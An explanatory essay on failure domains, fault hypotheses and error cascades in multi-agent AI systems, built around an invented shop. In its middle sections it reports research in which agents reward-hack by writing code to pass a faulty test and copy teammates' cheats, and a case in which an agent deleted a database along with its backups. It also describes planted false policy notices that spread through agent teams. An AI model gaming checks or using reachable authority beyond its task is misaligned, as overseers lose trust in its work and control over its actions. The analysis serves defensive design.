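# Failure domains in layered AI systems: deciding what a fault may affect, what must stay protected and what can be reset

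## What a failure domain is and what layers an AI system has

A failure domain is the set of parts in a system that a single fault in one of them can take down or corrupt together. Network engineers, aircraft designers and data centre operators draw these domains deliberately, so that they know in advance how much they will lose when something breaks. AI systems need the same treatment because a service that uses a language model has many other parts. The model runs on chips and serving software, and around it are memory, databases, payment systems and staff. Any of these can go wrong, and some can cause others to fail.

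On 13 November 2026, trouble with one or two routers stopped departures across the United States. It began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Nationwide Ground Stop*, an account the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published afterwards. The agency's network was receiving roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which its ageing equipment could not handle. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control en route traffic, and that flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them.

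Early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio facility in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked traffic from both. The FAA had backups, and Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, noted that switching to a backup radio seldom takes more than 60 seconds in a typical outage. Switching works well when one transmitter fails, but poorly when 17 centres have trouble at once.

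The companies involved still disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames two incompatible types of router and says a recent change from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse. The router's maker says the device worked as the installer had configured it. On either account, the network's design meant that a local problem at one or two remote sites could reach most of the country's control centres.

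### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. The word "adjudged" fits because somebody has to decide how far back to trace the causes, and L3Harris and the router maker stop at different points.

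A fault can lie dormant for a long time before it produces an error. Microsoft's email service Exchange Online went down for nearly a day, and 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. Microsoft blamed two bugs, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported that one of them had gone undetected for three months. An error may also never cause a failure, for example when a program overwrites a wrong value before anything reads it.

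Faults, errors and failures form a chain. When one part fails, the parts that rely on it receive bad service, which is an external fault for them. That fault may put them into a wrong state, an error, which makes them fail in turn.

"Correct service" is harder to define for AI systems than for most engineered systems. A service normally fails when it departs from its specification, but "help the customer" specifies very little. Avižienis and colleagues note that a service can also fail while meeting its written specification, because the specification left something out, and that people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. Anyone who wants to count failures therefore has to write down rules that a program or a person can check, such as "no refund above the price paid".

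### An invented shop

For example, an online shop might use AI to handle 10,000 customer conversations a day, about seven a minute. Its three agents all run on one language model, which an outside company hosts. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps. The research agent looks up orders and return rules, the refund agent pays money back, and the email agent writes to customers. A program called the orchestrator hands out the work and decides which agent acts next. The agents leave notes for one another in a shared memory. The shop also has an order database, a payment service, backups of its data, and a log of what every agent did.

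Suppose customers have 30 days to return goods. The research agent misreads a holiday promotion and writes in shared memory that they have 90. The misreading is the fault (one could also blame the promotion's wording) and the note is the error. The note has no effect unless an agent uses it. Here, the refund agent uses it to pay out on a 60-day-old order, and the email agent promises 90 days to the next customer who asks. If the shop takes as long to notice as the ground stop lasted, nearly 2,000 conversations will have taken place, though not all of them about returns.

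### Two views of one boundary

For this fault, the three agents and their memory are a single failure domain, even if they are separate boxes in the shop's diagram. One finds a failure domain by choosing a part and asking what else fails when it does.

A failure domain's boundary can also define a fault containment region, which is a set of parts that keeps working correctly whatever faults occur outside it. The term comes from the design of critical computers. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* also requires that no fault inside the region can make hardware outside it fail. To meet both conditions, each region needs its own power and clock, and electrical isolation at every connection. Some underwater vehicles also put a bulkhead between regions. Lala and Harper judged this separation impractical for every chip or circuit board, and settled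 on a whole computer as the realistic size for a region.

Kopetz (2004), in slides on safety-critical design, lists the region first in the fault hypothesis, the written list of faults that a design is meant to withstand. The slides list it as the "unit of failure". This connects the two views, because the designer must be prepared to lose the whole of a region that must also survive its neighbours' faults.

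The shop's order database is a fault containment region as long as the agents can only read from it, at a limited rate. If an agent crashes, loops or invents an order, the stored orders stay correct. If the shop lets the refund agent edit orders, the database becomes part of that agent's failure domain, even though the physical setup hasn't changed.

Lala and Harper warn that a region can contain a fault and still let wrong data out, so a system has to contain errors as well as faults. This matters a great deal for AI. If the shop gave the research agent its own machine, a crash would stay on that machine, but the note about 90 days would still get out, because it reads like any ordinary sentence and nothing about it looks wrong.

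(Avižienis and colleagues also use the phrase "failure domain", but for something else, namely whether a service goes wrong in its content or in its timing.)

### Blast radius, redundancy and security isolation

People often confuse three other terms with "failure domain". The first, blast radius, is everything that one fault or mistake can reach before something independent stops it, including things outside the system. If a refund agent overpays, its blast radius is every payment it sends before a daily limit or a member of staff stops it, even if it corrupts no other part of the shop.

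Redundancy means keeping spare copies, but those copies can share a failure domain. The Space Shuttle flew with four primary computers that ran the same software. If one computer's hardware broke, three remained. A software error could have affected all four, so the designers added a fifth computer with independently written code. Lala and Harper warn that without good management, the only thing extra copies guarantee is more frequent faults, since there is more equipment to break.

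Security isolation prevents people and programs from accessing data or taking actions without permission. The same mechanism often contains faults as well. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) name error containment as a primary purpose of enforced modularity, which includes mechanisms such as virtual memory that keep one program out of another's data. But a system can have security isolation without separate failure domains. For example, if two customers' records are encrypted with different keys on the same disk, neither customer can read the other's records, but both lose their records if the disk fails.

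### Cascade and common cause

In a cascade, one part's failure or wrong output causes failures in others. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, quotes Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb, who compares this to a broken traffic light. Cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is gridlocked. In the Exchange outage, which was similar, a bug coincided with heavier traffic and reduced capacity, and the load overwhelmed the servers during recovery.

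A common cause is a single event that affects several domains at once, without spreading from one to the next. The shop's false note, by contrast, is a cascade. A common cause would be the company hosting the model replacing it overnight with a version that confuses days and months. All three agents would start misjudging return dates at the same time, without passing the error to one another. They have a shared fate because they depend on the same model.

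The two need different defences. A check on every note in shared memory might catch the 90-day rule, but it would not stop the refund agent from misreading dates itself. A check that runs on the same model will probably misread them too.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell a common cause from coincidence. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had outages within days of the FAA's and Microsoft's. Deutscher reported that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, pointed to a shared pressure, which was that companies were patching vulnerabilities on a much larger scale than before. Fong-Jones thought the incidents had very little in common. The figures in Walker's article don't settle the question. That week had the most user reports of problems in a year, but the 30-day period had three major outages, compared with a typical five. Even if Clayton is right, patching would be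 a common cause only in a weak sense, because it raises the odds of a fault everywhere without triggering any two at once.

### The layers

*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) divides an AI system into eleven layers, from hardware and power at the bottom to agents at the top. Every part of the shop fits into seven of these layers. The harness is the ordinary software around a model. It builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its state.

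| Layer | What belongs to it | What a fault looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Processors, memory chips, network, power | A processor returns a wrong result and raises no alarm |
| Model weights | The numbers that training produced | Training has left the model too ready to accept whatever date a customer gives |
| Model serving | The software that loads the weights and answers requests | A routing mistake sends half the requests to an old version |
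| Harness and agent state | Prompts, conversation history, tool-running code | The harness cuts off the end of a long policy, and the exceptions with it |
| Coordination between agents | Orchestrator, shared memory | One agent's guess reaches the others as a fact |
| Tools and the outside world | Order database, payment service, email | The payment service pays but its reply gets lost, so the harness pays again |
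| Human control | Staff, alarms, log, backups, the means to stop the agents | So many alarms go off that staff miss the one that matters |

Most of these faults have nothing to do with the quality of the model. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, argues that this is true across the industry and lists common causes such as stale data, bad routing between versions, overload and slow rollback. The claim is plausible, but Vardhan gives no incident counts to support it. Vardhan also proposes that reliability equals model quality times system integrity, which treats the two as separate quantities. They aren't separate in agents, because a model's error can become stored data, as the research agent's misreading did within seconds.

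Cascades can stay within a layer or cross between layers in either direction. Xing and Lin expect upward cascades to be more common because the higher layers need the lower ones to work. They base this on the structure of the layers, not on measurements. Downward cascades are also easy to imagine. For example, an agent stuck in a loop can send so many requests that it overloads the serving layer for everyone else.

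The shop rents its bottom three layers. It cannot inspect the chips or repair the weights, and it may not hear about a change of model until after it happens. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. The less a system has done to tolerate another system's failures, the more it trusts that system. By that measure, a shop with no second model and no way to work without a model trusts its supplier completely, even if nobody decided that it should.

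### Three questions

The shop first has to decide what a fault may affect. It might tolerate a wrong answer in one conversation, but probably not the same wrong answer in the next thousand. It also has to decide what must survive the fault. Somebody must still be able to read the log, stop the refunds and reach a clean backup while the agents are malfunctioning. Finally, it has to decide what it can reset, which means returning something to a known good state by restarting, restoring or replacing it. Shared memory is a reasonable candidate, since last night's copy does not contain the 90-day note. The refunds and emails are external effects, or changes outside the system, so restoring the memory will not bring back the money or unsend the messages.

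## Listing the faults to plan for and how they spread

The shop cannot answer any of those three questions until it has decided which faults to plan for, because any boundary protects against only some faults. The read-only connection to its order database protects the stored orders, but it does not stop an agent from looking up the right address and emailing it to the wrong customer.

### The fault hypothesis

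This list is the fault hypothesis. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) calls it the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. For each part that fails as a unit, the list gives how the part can fail and how often. It also covers how to detect the failure, how long detection takes, and how long it takes to repair the state that the fault corrupted.

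The list of faults to plan for separates the faults a design covers from those it doesn't. Even perfect fault-tolerance machinery fails when an unlisted fault occurs, so the system's dependability is limited by how realistic the list is. Kopetz therefore keeps two lists. The first holds faults that must have no effect on essential services, such as the failure of any one chip. The second holds rare events, such as a burst of interference that briefly knocks out all communication and several computers. The designer prepares a separate plan for these events, called the "never-give-up" strategy.

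A system that defends only against listed faults may need a nearly complete list. Lala and Harper give an example in which a computer may fail at most once in a billion hours, although each of its redundant channels fails about once in 10,000 hours. A designer who lists the likely failures and defends against each one must then show that fewer than one fault in 100,000 will be of a kind missing from the list. Lala and Harper think proving this would be prohibitively expensive. They prefer to assume that a failed part may do anything, including stopping and restarting later, or sending different values to different receivers. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. This assumption covers every kind of fault, but it requires more redundant channels and more messages between them.

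The second approach suits agents better because the shop can list everything an agent's tools allow it to do, but not every way a language model might misread a returns policy. The shop can design the system on the assumption that the refund agent might send any refund the payment service will accept, to any customer, at any moment.

### Classes of fault

The mildest fault is stopping. A part that stops and sends nothing misleads nobody, and a spare can take over.

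Lateness is worse, because the caller cannot tell a slow part from one that has stopped. In some systems a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Lala and Harper mention advanced jet engines that can blow up if correct commands don't arrive every 20 to 50 milliseconds. A shop can wait longer, but its harness must still eventually stop waiting and retry.

When responses are late, retries can cause overload, where a part receives more work than it can handle. A flood of connection attempts overloaded the FAA's network. Agents can also cause overload, since an agent that gets an unhelpful search result may keep rewording and repeating the search until something stops it.

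A wrong value arrives on time and in the right format but is false. The 90-day note is an example. Inconsistent values are worse, because different receivers get, or accept, different things. In Kopetz's example, a faulty computer in a car with electronic brakes sends a braking command that is very slightly out of specification. The two left brakes accept it and the two right brakes reject it, so the car turns. All four brakes are working correctly, because each accepts every command the specification requires it to accept.

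Natural language makes it easy for two agents to interpret the same message differently. If the research agent writes "returns extended over the holidays", the refund agent might count the return period from the order date and the email agent from the delivery date. The email agent might then promise a refund that the refund agent declines to pay.

The class of fault determines how much redundancy a design needs. According to Kopetz, surviving k failed parts takes k + 1 copies if failed parts always go silent, 2k + 1 if the copies stay synchronised and a majority can outvote the wrong ones, and 3k + 1 if failed parts may do anything. For a single failure, that means two, three or four copies. The worst class occurs in practice: Lala and Harper report that engineers at their laboratory found the 3k + 1 rule in 1973 after seeing clocks fail arbitrarily. But these numbers are valid only if the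 copies fail independently, which four runs of one model do not.

### Fluent wrong answers

Computer hardware mostly fails by going silent. Kopetz summarises experiments in which researchers deliberately caused millions of faults. In tests of message timing, components with no error detector went silent about 50 times for every time they misbehaved in some other way. A detector inside the component raised the ratio to about 1,000 to 1. With an independent detector in the network, researchers had seen only silent failures.

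Language models tend to fail without crashing. Training pushes a model to answer whatever it receives, so when it makes a mistake, it usually still returns a fluent answer of normal length in the requested format. Checks built for crashes look for time-outs, error codes and malformed data, so the 90-day note passes all of them.

The next agent may not catch it either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a human colleague might question a dubious result, while an agent typically accepts it as a premise for its own work. Some of the experiments below show that this is too strong as a general rule, but it is a sensible default for planning.

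Serving software can produce the same kind of failure when there is nothing wrong with the model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a historical case in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs made its models' answers worse:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. A routine change to load balancing then pushed the share to 16% in the worst hour.
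- A misconfiguration on one type of server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word from the model's options. An earlier workaround had been hiding it, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround.

The servers stayed up and kept answering, so nothing looked like an outage. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the models often recovered well from isolated mistakes. Users complained, but the symptoms differed between platforms and didn't point to one cause. The routing error was also inconsistent in roughly Kopetz's sense. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users repeatedly got worse responses while others noticed nothing. A shop renting that model could have had one healthy agent and one degraded agent without being able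 to tell from the outside.

### Wrong actions within an agent's permissions

An agent can also do harm using only the permissions it is supposed to have. For example, the refund agent might refund a coat that the customer never sent back. The payment would go through because the agent is allowed to send refunds, the password is valid and the amount is below the price paid. Access controls can't prevent this because they restrict who can act without checking whether the action is a good idea.

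Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Each agent had five ordinary tools for reading, writing, testing and submitting code. Agents that cheated used these same tools, and nothing in the software stopped them from cheating.

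For the fault hypothesis, this class sets the worst case. Whatever an agent's permissions allow, the shop should assume the agent will eventually do.

### When one error becomes many

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It defines a cascading failure as a single fault, such as a hallucination, malicious input, corrupted tool or poisoned memory, that spreads across autonomous agents and compounds into system-wide harm. The 90-day note fits this definition, but the definition doesn't help predict whether a given fault will die out or spread through the system.

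A simple model does. Suppose each faulty output has n readers, and each reader adopts the error with probability q and passes it on in an output of its own. One faulty output then produces on average

R = n × q

new ones. Each of those produces R more, which makes R² in the second generation, R³ in the third, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit.

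| Readers (n) | Chance of adoption (q) | R | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | About 1.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | No finite limit |

Doubling the readers from two to four triples the damage. With four readers, raising the adoption rate from 20% to 30% removes the limit on the damage. A small change, such as adding an agent or using a model slightly more likely to accept what it reads, can take a system close to R = 1 from tolerable to uncontrolled.

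Whether an error spreads depends heavily on chance, which the averages don't show. With four readers and q = 0.2, there is a 41% chance that nobody adopts the error. Even in the runaway case, with R = 1.2, about 60% of errors die out by themselves. A month in which no error spreads widely is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

Shared memory changes what n means. The shop has only three agents, but a note in memory has a new reader every time a conversation retrieves it. Suppose 500 conversations a day read the 90-day note, a fifth of them accept it, and one in 50 of those writes a fresh note repeating the rule. After a full day R is 500 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 2. It reaches 1 after 12 hours. So n depends on how long an error stays in place, and fast detection lowers R just as surely as cutting connections does. (The refunds are a separate cost. They don't raise R, because nobody reads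 them as policy, but they still lose money.)

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, tested the first step of this model. They connected six copies of grok-4.3, planted a false claim in one, and gave each agent two, four or five neighbours. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim in every layout, so the average number of new adopters, n times q, rose from 0.667 with two neighbours to 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five. More usefully, q held steady as n grew. It could have fallen if agents that received more messages paid less attention to each one, and extra connections would then do less harm. Niu and colleagues also show that extra connections don't change R at all when each sender has a fixed communication budget.

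The model fits the later steps less well. On a subset of the tasks, Niu and colleagues let the error run its course. It reached only a third of the other agents in each of the two denser networks, even though R was above 1 in both. The model assumes there are always more agents that have not yet read the error, but with six agents there soon are none left.

The model also leaves out that readers may correct an error, or find it more convincing after hearing it from several sources. Most importantly, it treats each adoption as independent. An average of one third could mean that each reader independently accepts a third of errors, or that a third of errors convince every reader and the rest convince none. Agents running on the same AI model may be closer to the second case, where most errors would not spread but a few would spread to all the agents at once.

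### What the experiments found

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use a fuller model in which agents repeat an error each round until they drop it. The number of agents repeating the error grows at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here β is the chance that one exposure converts a reader in one round, δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in one round, and ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent has n readers, ρ is n. In the four layouts they fitted, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 and δ was never above 0.025, so agents picked up errors easily and rarely dropped them.

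Researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in setups with an agent assigned to review the work. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached 100% of agents, while an error planted in an outlying worker reached 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

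The 100% figures should be read with care because the first test put the false notice into the entry agent's instructions, which models are trained to obey. When Xie and colleagues inserted bare false claims as ordinary messages, the success rate was below 12% in most settings. Presenting the same claims as company policy raised it to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth. This is a concern for the shop because its false note cites a holiday promotion, so it looks like company policy even without an attacker's involvement.

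Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured each agent's response to errors separately. Their method, REPA, runs the same question with and without a planted error, and another model scores how much each agent's input and output change. From these pairs of runs, REPA fits two tables of coefficients per agent, one for how errors from the source and earlier agents carry into the agent's input, and one for how errors in the input carry into its output. It then predicts the error in the final answer by multiplying the coefficients along each path through the team and adding the results.

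The predicted rankings of conditions matched the measured rankings well, with an average correlation of 0.84 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a method that skips the intermediate agents. The predicted sizes were less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method is still practical because the estimates for each agent stabilized after about 100 paired measurements, which a team could collect in an afternoon.

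An error planted in one agent's input lowered team accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. The shared error is a common cause of failure, and on these tasks it did far more damage than any spread from agent to agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with a central coordinator only 4.4 times. These multiples are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, error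 amplification had no significant effect on performance. The 17.2 figure also cannot describe errors passing between the independent agents, because they never communicated. Their answers went into the final result without anyone comparing them.

Vaid's study is the largest of the four, with 17 experiments and 20,111 agents. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated once the record held a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% when it held only honest work. Removing the mark reduced cheating only slightly. When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Detecting the fault did not contain it, because the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it.

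Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying probably doesn't explain all of this cheating, since in a separate experiment, merely watching honest teammates fail the faulty test led 14% of agents to cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

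### Where the results disagree

Kim and colleagues report that central coordinators limit the spread of errors, while Xie and colleagues report that they broadcast errors. Both can be right. A coordinator filters what workers send it, which would explain why errors from outlying agents mostly did not spread, but nobody filters what the coordinator sends out. The shop's orchestrator therefore deserves a stricter entry in the fault hypothesis than any single agent.

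The estimates of how far a single error spreads are harder to reconcile. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an error lowered accuracy by a few points, while in those of Xie and colleagues it spread to whole teams. Part of the gap comes from what the studies count, since an agent can repeat a false claim while the team still answers correctly. The available evidence probably matters too. The question-answering teams had other documents to check against, whereas nothing in the frameworks' tasks contradicted the outdated notice. If so, the 90-day note is more dangerous when the written policy is missing from the agents' input.

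The choice of model may matter more than any of this. Most of Vaid's experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the same task, q ranged from zero to nearly one depending on the model. That ranking may not be stable, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

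Measured contagion can also be partly an artefact of the method. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) measured how far one agent's preferences about answers shift another's, and found average effects between 0.143 and 0.304, all well below 1. But the procedure still produced an average of 0.134 when coin flips replaced the judgements. Anyone measuring q should also run the same test with no error planted and subtract that result.

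None of these numbers applies directly to a shop, but they give a planner some reason not to assume that q is small just because the agents seem sensible when tested alone.

### The shop's fault hypothesis

The shop needs to estimate its rate of wrong answers, which it can do by sampling. If staff read 300 random conversations and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). With 10,000 conversations a day, the shop should therefore plan for 100 wrong answers a day.

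The experiments support using a pessimistic q for notes in shared memory. With q at 0.9 instead of 0.2, the 90-day note reaches R = 1 in under three hours instead of 12. If the shop catches bad notes within an hour, R stays below 0.4, so each bad note leads to fewer than one more on average.

The other figures below are invented, as the shop is, but each is specific enough for someone to find out that it is wrong.

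| Fault | Assumed rate | How the shop notices | Time allowed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted model or an agent stops | Once a week, for up to an hour | Requests time out | 1 minute |
| Replies arrive too late to use | Daily, at busy times | Response times rise | 5 minutes |
| One agent loops and overloads a tool | Once a month | Request counts jump | 5 minutes |
| An agent gives a customer a wrong answer | 100 a day | Staff sample conversations | 1 day |
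| A wrong note enters shared memory | 5 a day | A program compares notes with the written policy | 1 hour |
| Two agents read one note differently | Once a day | Refunds and emails don't match | 1 day |
| The orchestrator passes a false instruction to every agent | Once a month | A program compares instructions with the written policy | 10 minutes |
| One agent misuses any permission it has | Once a year | Refund or email totals pass a limit | 10 minutes |

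The shop promises to keep its essential services running through any of these faults, as long as they happen one at a time. Its second list covers three rare events: all the agents go wrong together after the supplier changes the model, a fault occurs while the log or the alarms are already down, or somebody plants false notes worded to convince. In any of these cases, the shop plans to stop refunds and outgoing emails and hand customers over to staff, who will respond slowly.

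The weakest assumption in the table is that only one agent misbehaves at a time, since all three share a model.

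## Tracing which parts would fail together

In its fault hypothesis, the shop promises that essential services will survive any one of the listed faults. To keep that promise, it has to know what else stops or goes wrong when a given part does. The shop's system diagram is a poor guide to this. It has a box for each agent and lines from the orchestrator to all three, because the developers divided the work that way. It has no line from the research agent to the refund agent, although the 90-day note passed from one to the other.

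Real systems have the same gap. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined the default settings of software that tests many agents in parallel. Each agent has its own task and conversation, but the software may still connect the agents through a common network, a writable service or a workspace. In one system, two attempts at the same task saved their results in different files, but the shared workspace let one attempt overwrite the other's results.

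Finding the real failure domains takes four steps. The first three each produce a graph, a set of arrows between parts, and the fourth combines the graphs. Every arrow should point from the part that goes wrong to the part it affects.

### Step 1: what each part needs in order to run

To build the needs graph, the shop asks, for each part, what would stop if it disappeared. The refund agent will not issue a refund without an order record, so an arrow runs from the order database to the agent. The agent also has arrows from the hosted model, the payment service and the server that runs the harness. It has none from shared memory, because it can work without notes.

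People can easily leave out things they don't think of as parts, such as the login service or the credit card that pays for the model. If the card expires, all three agents stop.

### Step 2: what each part can change

The change graph covers everything a part could alter, whether or not its job requires it, so the list of tools in an agent's prompt is not enough to build it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends following every credential, delegated role, network route, mounted file and helper service to whatever it can affect. An agent that cannot delete a backup directly might still take on an administrator's role, rewrite the access rules, find a stored password, or ask a less restricted program to delete it. Jarmak opens with a reported case in which an agent deleted a database using credentials that also reached its backups.

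The agent's reachable authority is everything these routes lead to. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on agents' permissions, describes two ways to measure it. One counts every resource the agent can access in a permission graph. The other counts only what the agent perceives it has authority over, given its current context. The full count is better for planning because the agent may later find a password it has no record of now.

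Authority can also spread when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which permission passes down a chain without anyone narrowing it. An agent whose only task is to summarise some documents should not inherit the right to edit them. One remedy is a macaroon, an access token to which the orchestrator can add limits, such as a single task or an expiry time, before passing it on. This works only if the service that receives the token can interpret the limits. Otherwise the shop should draw the second agent with all the same arrows as the first.

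Suppose the shop has a helper service of the kind Jarmak warns about. The email agent can schedule reminders to customers, and a small program called the scheduler sends them. The scheduler runs any job it receives, and it logs in with the administrator's password because that was the quickest way to set it up. In the change graph, the email agent can therefore reach anything an administrator can, although it is officially allowed only to send emails.

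### Step 3: what each part reads

A part can go wrong because of what it reads, even if nothing has permission to change the part itself. The read graph therefore includes databases, documents, shared memory, message queues and caches. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that poisoned content spreads more easily when agents share a memory than when each has its own.

Links through a store are hard to spot because neither agent's code has to mention the other. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for these links in source code. When one agent writes to a store and another reads from it, the program records a path from the first agent through the store to the second. It draws three graphs, showing the components each agent is built from, what each agent can trigger, and where information can flow. On 60 real projects, it found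 a median of 17 parts and 28 links per project, while one older tool found a median of four parts and no links.

### Step 4: everything the arrows reach

The domain of a fault that starts in part x, written D(x), is x and every part you can reach from it by following the arrows. You can find it by starting with a set that contains only x, then repeatedly adding every part that an arrow points to from a part already in the set, until there is nothing new to add.

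The search has to use all three graphs at once, because a route can cross from one graph to another. In the case of the 90-day note, the arrow from the research agent to shared memory is in the change graph, and the arrow from shared memory to the refund agent is in the read graph. Searching either graph alone would miss the route between the two agents.

Here are the shop's main parts and their links:

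| Part | Needs in order to run | Can change | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Server | The agents' tasks | Customer messages |
| Research agent | Hosted model, server | Shared memory | Orders, returns policy, shared memory |
| Refund agent | Hosted model, server, payment service, order database | Payments, shared memory | Orders, shared memory |
| Email agent | Hosted model, server, email service | Sent emails, scheduler's jobs, shared memory | Orders, shared memory |
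| Scheduler | Server | Anything an administrator can | Its list of jobs |
| Shared memory | Server | Nothing | Nothing |
| Order database | A separate server | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nightly backup | Backup storage | Stored copies | Orders, shared memory |

The trace starts from a wrong note by the research agent, and the first round adds shared memory. The second adds everything that reads shared memory: the refund agent, the email agent and the nightly backup. The third adds payments, sent emails, stored copies and the scheduler. The fourth adds whatever the administrator's password opens, including the orchestrator and the order database. The agents can use the scheduler to get around their read-only access to the order database, so the database is not the fault containment region it appeared to be.

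The map also suggests an easy repair, which is to give the scheduler a password that can only send emails. The orchestrator and the order database would then drop out of the domain, but the backups would stay in because tonight's copy of shared memory will include the note.

Two-way links need no special treatment. All three agents read from and write to shared memory, so each is in the others' failure domains. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) handles loops by making a separate copy of each agent for every pass, because its method requires a graph without loops. A search that skips parts it has already visited does not need the copies.

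Narayanan and Nagaraj designed their method for banks. When an agent fails a test, the system blocks every agent downstream of it. Their proof that the blocked agents are exactly those reachable from the failed one is sound, but it follows almost directly from the blocking rule. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked six and left ten running. This confirms the expected count but doesn't test whether real errors spread along the modeled connections.

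D(x) is a worst case, because most errors will die out along the way, for the reasons that made R so sensitive to chance, and a check may stop others. The shop should mark each check on the arrow it guards but keep the arrow, since the check might fail. Wang and colleagues similarly draw human approval as a separate point between the agent and the tool.

### Separate in one graph, joined in another

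Each of the three graphs shows how a different kind of fault spreads. A part that stops affects whatever needs it, a false value affects whatever reads it, and a misused permission affects whatever it can change. The refund agent is connected to shared memory in the read graph but not in the needs graph, so a memory crash doesn't stop refunds, but a false note in memory can cause a wrong refund.

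Developers often give each coding agent its own worktree, a separate folder of working files from the same code repository. If an agent breaks its own files, the others' files stay intact. But Jarmak notes that the worktrees still share the repository's branch references and other records, so a change to those can affect all the agents at once.

Advice about isolation can be right about one dependency graph and omit another. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells AgentCore, a set of services for running agents. AWS's *Establish modular, fault-isolated layers* tells customers to treat four AgentCore layers as separate failure domains: Runtime, which runs the agents; Memory; Gateway, which handles routing; and Identity, which handles authentication. If Memory becomes unavailable, routing and authentication should continue, and the agent can fall back on the current conversation.

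This is good advice about outages, but a basic health check would pass a memory service that is running normally and returns the 90-day note. The separation may also work in only one direction. An agent can do without long-term memory for an hour, but it may not be able to use any of its tools if it can't prove its identity.

AWS's *Build resilient generative AI agents*, a guide from September 2025, focuses more on what agents read. It uses "shared fate" for a failure in one component that cascades across boundaries and affects the whole agent. That definition describes a cascade, but the guide also tells developers to identify shared dependencies. One of its examples is a knowledge base that returns irrelevant search results, which mislead the rest of the workflow. The guide also recommends designing each custom tool as its own containment domain.

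Both documents are vendor guidance without measured results. AWS rates the risk of not separating the layers as "High" but doesn't report how much separating them reduces customers' losses. The four layers are a reasonable first list of parts to map, but whether they are separate domains in a particular system depends on the arrows between them.

### Why an instruction removes no arrow

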